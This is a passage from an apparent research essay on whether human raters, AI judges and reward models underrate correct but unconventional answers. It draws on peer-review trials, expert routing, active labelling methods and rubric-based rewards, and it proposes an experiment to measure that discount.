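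The factual error counts are more revealing because Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from them. Crowd-workers saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers, who checked a sample carefully, found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers were more accurate at least partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have affected their counts.

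Answers full of long words and technical terms, however, got slightly higher ratings than ordinary ones. Raters may therefore mind an answer that sounds unsure more than one that is hard to read. A careful writer has good reason to hedge a surprising claim, and an unconventional correct answer would then be rated lower for both the surprise and the hedge.

Hosking and colleagues used models that are long out of date, but the models' age affects their answers more than it affects how people react to a confident tone. Confidence that raters underreward correct answers is about 85% for both hedged and unfamiliar wording. The size of the penalty is less certain.

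### Do AI judges share the taste for familiar text?

AI models now make many of these comparisons, so the wording penalty could shrink or grow depending on how they rate unusual wording. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied whether training makes a model favor predictable writing. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through the later stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

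Training made the models' own writing more predictable, but it hardly changed how often they judged the more predictable story to be better. The best estimate of the shift towards that story was under one percentage point for every trained judge. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten story prompts, and the data allow a shift of up to about 5 points for pairs that differed widely in predictability. Training did make some judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

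The study measured only how much training adds to a judge's preference for predictable stories. The OLMo-2 base model already leaned slightly towards them before any further training. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which AI judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did. Short stories have no correct answer, so the result may not apply to mathematics or advice. The result still weakens the idea that AI judges become steadily more conventional as developers train them.

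Asking for originality instead may not help. When asked which story was more creative, one of the trained judges preferred a version with its words in random order 87% of the time.

### When unfamiliarity should cost little

Raters have no reason to rely on how conventional an answer looks if they can see an error at a glance. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested this with pictures in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. One request specified an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture showed a cockroach, and the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. Six people with academic training judged 900 such pairs, and the majority picked the correct but less typical picture in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on the subject.

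Reward models fitted to human feedback on images did much worse, picking the correct picture in only 25% to 62% of pairs. GPT-5 picked it in 51% to 56%. One explanation is that typical pictures are usually also correct in ordinary training data, so a reward model can fit the labels well by scoring typical pictures highly. It then fails when the correct picture is the less typical one. If this also happens with text, a reward model can be bad even when raters judge well. I am about 85% confident that human raters will be fair to answers they can check at a glance.

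A correct answer that adds modest novelty to a familiar approach should also lose little reward. Moderately novel grant proposals scored well, and journals favoured papers that added an unusual element to a conventional base. An equivalent answer might use the textbook method with one unexpected shortcut. Nobody has tested this with preference raters. *Verbalized Sampling* assumed that each step away from typical text has the same effect, so it could not have detected higher ratings for slightly unusual text. Confidence in this prediction is about 65%.

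A plainly bad rival should also protect an unconventional answer from being underrewarded. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different question. Crowd-workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 3.5 points. Deducting 0.39 points for unfamiliar wording would lower that rate only to 96%, whereas against an equally good rival it would lower the rate from 50% to 40%. Confidence in this prediction is about 95%, though plainly bad rivals become rarer as models improve.

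Crowd-workers also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although these answers came from the same model and were no less accurate in themselves. A poor impression of an answer in one respect thus lowered its ratings in others. Raters may likewise mark down a correct answer for faults it doesn't have if one part of it seems wrong to them.

| Kind of correct answer | Evidence from peer review | Test in preference data | Confidence |
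|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored too low** | | | |
| Conclusion contradicts a common belief | Small, mostly old experiments find a penalty | Partial: the data record users' beliefs, not raters' | 90% |
| Looks strange and takes long to check | No experiment varied reading time | Untested | 75% |
| Rests on another field | Distant evaluators were more generous | Untested | 50% |
| Unusual method, expected result | Reviewers were close to neutral | Untested with human raters | 65% |
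| Unfamiliar wording | Only indirect | Measured: 59% to 41% against a more typical rival | 85% |
| Hedged wording | None | Tested by Hosking and colleagues | 85% |
| **Little affected** | | | |
| Checkable at a glance | None | Tested with pictures | 85% |
| Modest novelty in a familiar frame | Large studies find no penalty or a bonus | Untested | 65% |
| Set against a plainly bad rival | Reviewers agree best on weak work | Tested with misplaced answers | 95% |

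### Isn't it sensible to distrust the unusual?

A rater could accept all these predictions and still defend choosing familiar answers. Most unconventional answers are wrong, so the familiar one is usually the right choice. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one conventional and one unconventional answer, and 70% of the conventional answers and 10% of the unconventional ones are correct, independently of each other.

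| Which answers are correct | Pairs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Only the conventional one | 0.70 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 630 |
| Only the unconventional one | 0.10 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 30 |
| Both | 0.70 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 70 |
| Neither | 0.30 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 270 |

In 660 pairs, exactly one answer is correct. A rater who always picks the conventional answer without reading either is right in 630 of them, or about 95%, but wrong in all 30 where the unconventional answer is correct.

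A more careful rater can have lower overall accuracy. Someone who ignores appearances and checks every pair with 90% accuracy gets 594 of the 660 right, including 27 of the 30 in which the unconventional answer is correct. A developer who compared the two raters by overall accuracy would still prefer the one who never reads the answers. Because the conventional answer is correct 21 times as often as the unconventional one, a rater who wanted to be right as often as possible would also choose it unless their check was more than about 95% accurate.

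It is therefore rational for a rater judging a single pair to distrust the unconventional answer. This distrust is also useful where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as advice on a drug dose, because wrong unconventional answers outnumber correct ones nine to one. Telling raters to be more generous to unconventional answers would lead them to reward many bad ones.

The same rule produces poor training data. A label is useful for what it adds about the particular answers being rated, and a rater who always picks the conventional answer adds nothing that a program couldn't work out from the wording. A developer who wants to favour conventional answers can do so with a few lines of code after the labels are collected, but can't recover from this rater's labels which 30 strange answers were right.

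The rule also becomes less accurate as more unconventional answers are correct. If half of better models' unconventional answers were correct, always choosing the conventional answer would be right in only 70% of the pairs with one correct answer. Raters who get no feedback couldn't notice the change, and their labels would still agree with one another. Developers could notice it by measuring accuracy separately on the pairs where only the unconventional answer is correct, if they can identify those pairs.

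### An experiment that could settle it

To measure the discount, researchers need correct answers that differ only in how familiar they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with stories but failed. When they asked a model for an improbable story, it wrote one about as predictable as before. When they made its word choice more random, the stories became less predictable, but some stopped making sense. When they picked the least predictable of its ordinary stories, some of those were broken too. They read eight pairs closely and preferred the more predictable story in six, a preference that may have been justified.

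Questions with definite answers avoid much of this difficulty, because researchers can verify that every version is correct. They could start with a conventional correct solution and have experts rewrite it in three ways, changing only the method, only the field it draws on, or only the wording, while keeping the length about the same. Other experts, who don't know the purpose of the study, would then reject any version that was less clear or less complete than the original.

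Conclusions need different treatment, since a question has only one correct conclusion. Researchers can instead compare two almost identical questions that have different correct answers. In the Monty Hall problem, switching doors helps only because the host knows where the car is. If the host instead opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching makes no difference. The popular answer, that switching makes no difference, is therefore wrong in the usual version and right in the altered one. Researchers could build other pairs like this and ask raters for their own answer first, which would finally show how people judge a conclusion they reject.

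A separate group should rate how unconventional each version is. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems. The scales included uncommonness (how few people would think of the solution) and remoteness (how far it is from everyday ideas). The participants' originality ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.44 to 0.47, with scores from an earlier panel of engineers, so each version would need several raters. AI models would be a poor substitute because, after seeing examples, the models tested gave nearly the same rating on every scale, with correlations of up to 0.99.

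Preference raters would then compare each version with the same rival. If the conventional version wins a share p of its comparisons and the unconventional version wins a share q, the discount on the reward model's scale is

discount = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

For example, if the conventional version beats a wrong rival 80% of the time and the unconventional one beats it 65% of the time, the discount in log-odds is 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77. Repeating the comparison with a correct rival and with a plainly bad one would test whether the discount matters most in close contests.

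The experiment also needs wrong answers written in the same unconventional styles. If an unconventional style lowers the ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, raters can still tell them apart but are marking down the style itself. If raters become worse at telling them apart, the style is interfering with their judgement.

Two further random assignments would separate the causes. Some raters would get one minute per pair and others ten. If haste causes the discount, the discount should be larger with one minute, especially for answers that are slow to check. Researchers would also tell some raters, truthfully, that the strange answers in their batch are correct as often as the familiar ones. Raters who distrust strange answers only because they are usually wrong should then stop marking them down, so any remaining discount would reflect taste.

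A moderately sized experiment would be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 41%, about the size of the measured typicality bias, it would need roughly 480 independent judgements per group. Judgements of the same question are not independent, so the real number would be higher, and it would be better to add more questions than more raters per question.

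## Would sending answers to experts help?

Someone who knows probability theory can check vos Savant's answer instead of going by how it looks. Expert routing means sending each answer to raters who know its subject. In the earlier example, where only 20% of raters could check a correct but strange answer, that answer won 43% of its comparisons. If routing raised the share of raters who can check to 80%, the answer would win

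0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

or 82% of them, and adding more raters would then help instead of hurting.

Extra time and a search engine do little to make up for a lack of this knowledge. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. AI models have since overtaken the experts on this test, but the gap between the two groups of people still shows how little a capable outsider can check.

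### What an extra expert changes in peer review

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomized trial of 129 manuscripts at a Spanish medical journal. All the manuscripts went to the usual two clinical reviewers, and some also went to a statistician. Two evaluators who didn't know which papers a statistician had seen scored each paper before and after revision, on a scale from 36 to 180. Among the 115 papers that could be analysed, scores rose by about 10.1 points with a statistician and about 4.6 without one. The difference of 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7) is less than a third of the typical spread in the papers' initial scores.

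The statistician was also a third reader, and any third reader might have found something to improve. The journal would have had to give the other papers a third clinician to separate the two effects. The largest gains were in describing quantitative methods and reporting clearly, followed by study design, which suggests that statistical knowledge mattered. But organization and style improved too, and improving those doesn't require a statistician. An earlier trial at the same journal, which Boudreau also reviews, had only 43 manuscripts and found a gain of 1.35 points that could have been due to chance.

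Librarians had a different effect. In *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types*, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) randomized 400 manuscripts at three BMJ group journals to have a librarian as an extra reviewer or not. The manuscripts summarized earlier research, so their value depended on how thoroughly their authors had searched for it, and librarians are experts in such searches. Editors rejected 98 of the manuscripts assigned a librarian and 70 of the others, a difference of 13.8 percentage points (3.9 to 23.8). Among the papers that came back revised, the quality of the searches and of their reporting didn't detectably differ between the groups.

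Boudreau considers the extra rejections the more important result and notes that they make the revised papers hard to compare, because the librarians may have changed which papers avoided rejection. The trial again added a reader as well as expertise. No one established whether the additional rejected papers deserved rejection, and the rejection rate would rise whether experts found more real faults or objected to more sound work.

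Preference rating resembles the librarian trial more than the statistician trial. Authors can use a statistician's comments to repair a paper, but a preference label only records which answer the rater chose, so an expert's knowledge improves the label only if it changes that choice.

### Better informed and less neutral

Reviewers who work close to an applicant's subject know more about it, but they may also want it to succeed. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated these effects in grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health. Better information should help good applications in the reviewers' area and hurt weak ones, whereas partiality should help both.

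An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method, which used almost 100,000 applications. Reviewers counted as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li instead compared applicants whose applications were reviewed at the same meeting and who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Li measured quality by counting citations to the resulting papers, including those from unfunded applications.

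In the draft, each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Committees with close reviewers were also better at picking the applications that later earned more citations. This improvement slightly outweighed the harm from favoring close applicants. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

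In the medical school's grant competition, by contrast, close evaluators gave lower scores. The two studies measured closeness differently. Li's close reviewers had cited the applicant, so they may have known and admired that person, whereas the medical school hid the applicants' names. Kellogg Insight's *When the experts are biased* quotes Li's explanation that scientists tend to like their own fields and may benefit personally when similar research gets funded. AI answers have no named author and bring no money to the rater's field, so the anonymous competition is probably the better guide, though raters could still prefer the methods of their own field.

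### When an expert's strictness cancels

A strict expert can still compare two answers fairly if they mark both down equally. Suppose a probability theorist takes 0.86 points off every answer in probability theory, the same as the gap in scores between the closest and most distant evaluators in the medical school's competition. Two answers that deserve 8 and 6 then get 7.14 and 5.14. They are still 2 points apart, so the better answer is as likely to win as before.

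The result changes when only one answer is close to the expert's field. Suppose a textbook solution to the Monty Hall problem and the argument from pigeons both deserve a 7. The theorist gives the textbook solution 6.14 on average and the pigeon argument 7. Each score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the competition. If the chance variations are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 × √2, or 2.4. The textbook solution then wins with probability

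P(textbook wins) = Φ(−0.86 / 2.4) ≈ 0.36

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The borrowed argument wins 64% of the time, an advantage of about 0.57 points on the reward model's scale.

If experts judge work in their own field more strictly, they give an advantage to answers from other fields, and wrong answers benefit as much as correct ones. The theorist notices more weaknesses in the textbook solution than in the claims about pigeons, while a specialist in animal behaviour judges those claims more strictly. If the theorist instead favours familiar methods, as Li's reviewers favoured their own area, the theorist will prefer the textbook solution to the borrowed argument.

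### Do experts distrust novelty less?

The novelty discount doesn't cancel in the same way, because usually only one of the two answers is unfamiliar. Sending the pair to an expert would shrink the discount only if experts mind unfamiliarity less than other people do, and there was no clear evidence of that in the medical school's competition.

Narrow expertise might even increase the discount. In *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023) worked with NASA to have 374 people rate 101 designs for space robots. Each person rated a random selection for novelty, feasibility and overall quality. Those who knew either robotics or aerospace, but not both, gave feasibility nearly 30% more weight in their quality ratings than outsiders did. People who knew both fields showed less of this tendency. They commented more on how the whole design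 worked, while single-field experts concentrated on its parts. Expertise was not randomly assigned, so people who knew both fields may have differed in other ways. Nobody built the robots, so the single-field experts' caution may have been justified.

*Do you see what I see?* (2025) is more favourable to experts. It argues that earlier studies got inconsistent results because they confused being an expert with being the decision-maker. In an experiment with 139 people who judged scholarly ideas, expertise made people more likely to recognise and select novel ones. Being the decision-maker made them less likely to do so and weakened the benefit of expertise. Eleven months of data from a large European company supported these opposing effects. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where two of the researchers work, reports that decision-makers pay more attention to risk, and suggests that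 experts with little responsibility for the decision should assess the ideas first.

A preference rater has no budget to protect, which should reduce the novelty discount. But a rater who is asked which answer the assistant should give may feel responsible for the user who receives it, and choose the safer one. A developer could instead ask experts which statements are false and leave the choice of answer to a later step. Nobody has tested whether this reduces the novelty discount in preference labels.

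Experts can also share a conviction that outsiders lack. Mahoney's behaviourists were specialists in the subject of the paper they marked down, and nearly 1,000 of the people who wrote to vos Savant had PhDs. Sending answers to experts should work well for a misconception that specialists have already given up, such as the belief that a probability density can't exceed one, but badly when the correct answer contradicts what specialists believe.

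### Routing by the question or by the answer

Most ways of assigning raters match them to the topic of the question. A question about the Monty Hall problem goes to someone who knows probability, who can judge a textbook solution well. But if an answer relies on evidence from pigeons, the same person can't tell whether pigeons really learn to switch doors.

We can compare the two approaches using the overlap measure from the medical school's competition. Suppose there are only two subject terms, probability and animal learning. The question has only the term probability, and the pigeon answer has both. The table gives the overlap for three invented raters.

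| Rater's published papers | Overlap with the question | Overlap with the pigeon answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on probability | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 on animal learning | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 on probability, 4 on animal learning | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The answer goes to the first rater if raters are matched to the question, but to the third if they are matched to the answer. The third rater can check both the mathematics and the claim about pigeons, and resembles the two-field experts in the NASA study.

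To match raters to answers, a developer has to generate the answers first, then label each one with the subjects it draws on, which an AI model could probably do. The developer also needs to know which subjects each rater understands, not just that they have a science degree. When an answer combines two fields, often no available rater will know both. Two specialists could each check the part they understand, but neither could properly judge which answer is better overall.

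Matching answers to experts by subject terms only helps when an answer borrows from another field. Vos Savant's million-door argument for the Monty Hall problem and a textbook calculation would both be labeled "probability", so they would go to the same expert. An unusual method within one field needs a rater who is willing to follow it, and a list of publications doesn't show whether someone is.

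### What specialist raters have achieved

For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues matched raters to the type of task. They required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. General questions had no such requirement. Raters could search the web but not use AI models.

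Reward models fitted to parts of this dataset give a rough idea of what models learn from the specialists' labels. On the programming questions in JudgeBench, a test in which one answer of each pair is correct, a model fitted only to the programmers' labels chose correctly 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing. A model fitted only to the science specialists' labels reached 66.7%. These scores are consistent with a test of 42 programming questions, which would make the gap five answers. The programmers' model also scored lower on the code section of another test, RM-Bench, at 65.5% against 68.5%.

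The programmers may have known which code worked. Wang and colleagues had told them to consider comments and established coding style as well as correctness, and suspect that this explains the poor result, since the tests measure only correctness. An expert given such instructions is supposed to mark down unconventional code even when it works. More expertise would not correct this, because the expert is doing what the developer asked.

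In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), raters judged AI-written research reports either on existing questions near their field (the near-expert setting) or on questions they had written themselves about a topic they knew intimately (the deep-expert setting). An AI judge's overall scores matched the raters' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs in the near-expert setting and 57.3% of 75 pairs in the deep-expert setting. With so few pairs, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the questions also differed between settings.

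In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed raters the cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about which passages were irrelevant. In both settings, raters insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts tended to adopt the AI's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. If an AI judge shares the common preference for familiar answers, a near-expert who sees its verdict may confirm it. Developers who want an independent opinion should therefore collect it before showing the rater what the AI chose.

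Experts are not always right. Three communication specialists who rated conversations for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) sometimes disagreed for good reasons, and the paper concludes that their labels should not count as ground truth. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes ratings that serve as evidence about some fact from ratings with other uses, and for the first kind, raters should be chosen for what they know. But a statistician has no special authority on whether a friendly paragraph is nicer to read than a bare table, so there is little reason to expect that sending answers to experts would reduce the penalty for unfamiliar wording.

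### Choosing which comparisons people see

Experts are too expensive to judge everything. Hwang and colleagues paid an average of $31 an hour, and comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each of the three pairwise labels cost about $8. Simple judgements cost far less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 530 human labels cost $44, or about 8 cents each, and 25,000 AI labels cost $29, or about a tenth of a cent each. In three cases out of four, classifiers trained on the AI labels did better than those trained on the full set of human labels, which cost $316. Recognising hate speech is a different task from checking an unusual proof, but these prices explain why developers reserve people for selected cases.

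*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to choose which pairs of answers people should label. An AI model labels every pair, and the developer fits a reward model to those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. People relabel pairs near the bottom of the ranking, the developer refits the reward model, and the cycle repeats. On two public datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work. At $8 a label, having experts label 100,000 pairs would cost $800,000, while having them label 6% of those pairs would cost $48,000.

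The saving depends on the confident labels being right. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, from the confident end, to make sure the AI model has broadly understood the task. That is fewer than 100 checks in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. If one confident label in 100 wrongly rejected a strange but correct answer, the checkers would expect to see at most one such case, so they would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

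The system could also reverse correct labels at the other end of the ranking. When the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the system reverses it automatically, because such labels are usually mistakes. Suppose the AI model nearly always prefers familiar answers but has correctly chosen a strange one. That label contradicts the general pattern, so the system could reverse it before any expert saw the pair.

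Disagreement between AI models is another possible signal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93% of texts where AI models agreed, but on only 60% where the models disagreed. Model disagreement is therefore a good way to find difficult cases, but one expert's opinion is least dependable on those cases. This method also misses mistakes that all the models make.

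Some systems choose the rater too. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects conversations and raters together, and allows a rater's reliability to vary with the subject. A common way to represent reliability is to add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

If A deserves one point more than B, a rater with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A rater with β = 0 guesses. If β can't be negative, no value makes a rater more likely to pick the worse answer, so the formula treats unreliability purely as noise. In the Monty Hall experiment, where 87% of people chose wrongly, a system that inferred both the scores and β from the choices would score the wrong answer higher and classify most of the raters as reliable, and it might then send them more questions on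 probability.

Developers could look for the discount by having experts review a random sample of pairs in which the AI judge rejected the less typical answer. A base model can easily measure typicality, as in the earlier work on wording. Most of the rejected answers would be worse, but the sample would show how many were not. Expert labels could also guide the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its AI labellers the guideline that human raters follow, along with up to eight labelled examples. Examples in which experts chose a strange answer for good reasons might help, though an AI model could just as easily copy an expert's prejudices.

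### Who is expert enough?

An expert's objection is worth less when the model knows more than the expert does. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in some subject, and an expert's check gives the correct verdict 65% of the time, borrowing the GPQA experts' score as a rough figure. If the expert objects to an answer, the probability that the answer is nevertheless right is

0.90 × 0.35 / (0.90 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.65) = 0.83

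In this simple set-up, an objection is more likely right than wrong only if the expert's checks are more accurate than the model's answers.

Experts can remain useful for longer than this suggests. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a score on exam questions may understate how well someone can judge a finished argument. Choosing between two answers is also less demanding. If exactly one of them is right and nothing else favours either, an expert who picks correctly 65% of the time still adds information. But if the model gives one answer far more often than the other, that frequency is also a clue to which is right, and an expert who picks the rarer answer needs to be more accurate than the clue.

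A degree doesn't measure this ability. Lane and colleagues gave their evaluators a robotics test as well as asking about their background. Developers could also test raters, using finished answers whose correctness is already known. The test should include some strange but correct answers, because an expert tested only on conventional ones may have passed by recognising what a good answer usually looks like.

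Finding people who pass may be difficult. The BMJ journals sometimes had to invite eight or more librarians before one agreed to review a paper, even though searching the medical literature is an established profession. If an answer uses a new method that only a few people understand, there may be nobody to send it to. A formal proof or a program that tests the result would then be a better check of correctness than the nearest available expert.

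## Would scoring against written criteria help?

Experts are scarce, but an expert needs to list the requirements for a good answer only once. Other people, or an AI model, can then check thousands of answers against that list. Journals have tried something similar with checklists, and funding agencies with scored criteria.

### Checklists in peer review

The Spanish trial that added a statistician to some papers also tested a reporting guideline, a checklist of details a study should report, such as how the researchers chose their sample size. Cobo and colleagues sent it to the clinical reviewers of about half the papers. Among papers without a statistician, quality rose by 4.7 points on the 36-to-180 scale with the checklist and 4.5 without it. Across all the papers, the checklist's estimated effect was 0.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1). Nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used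 the checklist, so the trial measured only the effect of sending it with a letter.

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a later trial at the same journal, in which a senior statistician personally applied the guidelines. The trial randomly assigned 51 of 92 papers to have the statistician's list of missing items sent to their authors. Overall quality improved in 43% of these papers and 20% of the others. The average gain was 0.25 points larger for these papers on a five-point scale, but chance could explain that difference (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). The trial also can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the expert who applied it.

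In the largest test, giving reviewers written criteria made almost no difference to how completely authors reported their work. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly and asked them to check each one. In 243 published clinical trials, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. In 178 published plans for trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

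One reason for such small effects is that a checklist doesn't supply knowledge. It can remind a clinician to look for a sample-size calculation, but the clinician still has to know whether the calculation is right. In the 2007 trial, papers that also had a statistician improved by 11.3 points with the checklist and 9.1 without it. A list may be more useful when someone involved understands it, but the difference could also be chance. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the results of the emailed reminders, since checking whether a paper mentions an item takes little expertise. Reviewers may have ignored the email, or authors may not have made the changes reviewers asked for.

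A checklist seems to work better when completing it is the reviewer's only task. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers trained to use an online checklist detected poor reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. An AI model that scores answers against a rubric works in much the same way, because it has to judge every item.

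In 2022, Elsevier added nine set questions to the review forms of 220 journals. *Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) examined 107 manuscripts from 23 of those journals. Pairs of reviewers made the same recommendation 41% of the time, up from 31% at those journals in earlier years. This wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may have caused the rise. The questions did get reviewers to cover more topics. Many reviewers also pasted in a traditional report, which typically covered only four of the nine. Even when answering the same questions, reviewers agreed least about whether the statistics were sound (52%) and whether the data supported the conclusions (53%), compared with 72% for the paper's structure and flow. Those two questions matter most for a correct but surprising result.

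### How much each criterion counts

Two reviewers can give a paper identical scores on every criterion and still reach different verdicts, because they may weight the criteria differently. Suppose a novel paper scores 9 for novelty and 4 for its experiments, and a safe paper scores 4 for novelty and 8 for its experiments. A reviewer who gives novelty 60% of the weight prefers the novel paper by 7.0 to 5.6, while one who gives it 20% prefers the safe paper by 7.2 to 5.0.

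Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that this weighting can defeat an institution's own aims. The US funding agency NIH says it wants innovation, but an analysis of 32,546 applications from 2010 found that it counted for little. A one-point change in the score for methods went with a change of 6.7 points in the overall score, and a one-point change in the score for innovation with only 1.4. (Lee finds these figures odd for a scale from 1 to 9. NIH multiplies its final scores by ten, which probably explains them.)

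NIH has since merged innovation and significance into one factor, the importance of the research, for applications due from 25 January 2025. NIH's *Reviewer Guide* calls this factor the primary driver of the overall score. *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (NIH, 2026) offers interviews with panel chairs, which can't establish whether unusual proposals now do better. Comparing scores before and after the change will be difficult because reviewers no longer score innovation separately, so the 2010 calculation for innovation alone can't be repeated. The 2025 government shutdown also led to the cancellation of more than 500 review meetings, according to Reed (2026) in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*.

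Organizers can try to set the weight of each criterion themselves. In 2013 the organizers of the AI conference AAAI wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on one criterion and no 1 on any other. Many reviewers ignored the rule, and Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, point out that a boring paper could qualify through clear writing alone.

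Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning a common rule from the reviews instead. Among rules in which a higher score on a criterion never lowers the verdict, they choose the one that comes closest to the verdicts reviewers gave. In the simplest case, where everyone reviews the same papers and agrees on the criterion scores, the rule gives each paper the median verdict. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, applied a related method to reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer weighed the criteria the same way.

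A scoring rule common to all reviewers protects an unusual paper from one reviewer with eccentric priorities, but not from priorities that most reviewers share. If the typical reviewer gives novelty little weight, the rule will impose that weight on the few who value it more.

### Do people reward what they say they value?

A developer could start a rubric by asking people what makes an answer good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well what people say they value matches their ratings. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models on a scale from 1 to 100.

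People said they cared most about helpfulness and factuality. The survey had no question about length, but of all the features measured, length was the most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for its other features and the model that wrote it. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher.

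People who valued a quality more did not give noticeably more weight to the text feature chosen to represent it. This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge because the features were crude. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalized words, which can't distinguish a true statement from a false one. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong in it.

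People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so a rater who sincerely tries to reward factuality may still reward length. The study used models from 2023 and was observational, so it can't prove that adding words raises a rating, but in a randomized trial at NeurIPS, padded reviews did receive higher ratings.

Specific statements were a better guide to how much weight people gave to length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less, and those who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. A rubric should likewise work better with specific criteria. "The answer is factual" lets a judge rely on a general impression, while "the answer gives the chance of winning by switching as two thirds" makes that much harder.

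### How a rubric becomes a reward

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of AI models published in 2025, uses criteria of this kind. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each with points to add or deduct. An AI model checks every answer against the criteria for its conversation.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of scoring to train models. Someone first writes criteria for a question and gives each one a weight. The model in training then answers the question, and an AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets. In its simplest form, the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

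reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored one, this scoring is the same as the automatic checking that developers already use in mathematics.

In one common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and answers with rewards below it less likely. A correct answer can therefore become less likely just because the rubric gives other answers more points.

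Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in a solution that happens to reach the right result. It also reports that training with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones did better than either method alone. Some researchers now extract criteria from web pages instead of asking experts. That is cheaper, but the criteria will probably reflect what web pages usually contain, which puts an unconventional answer at a disadvantage.

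### Scoring the expected route

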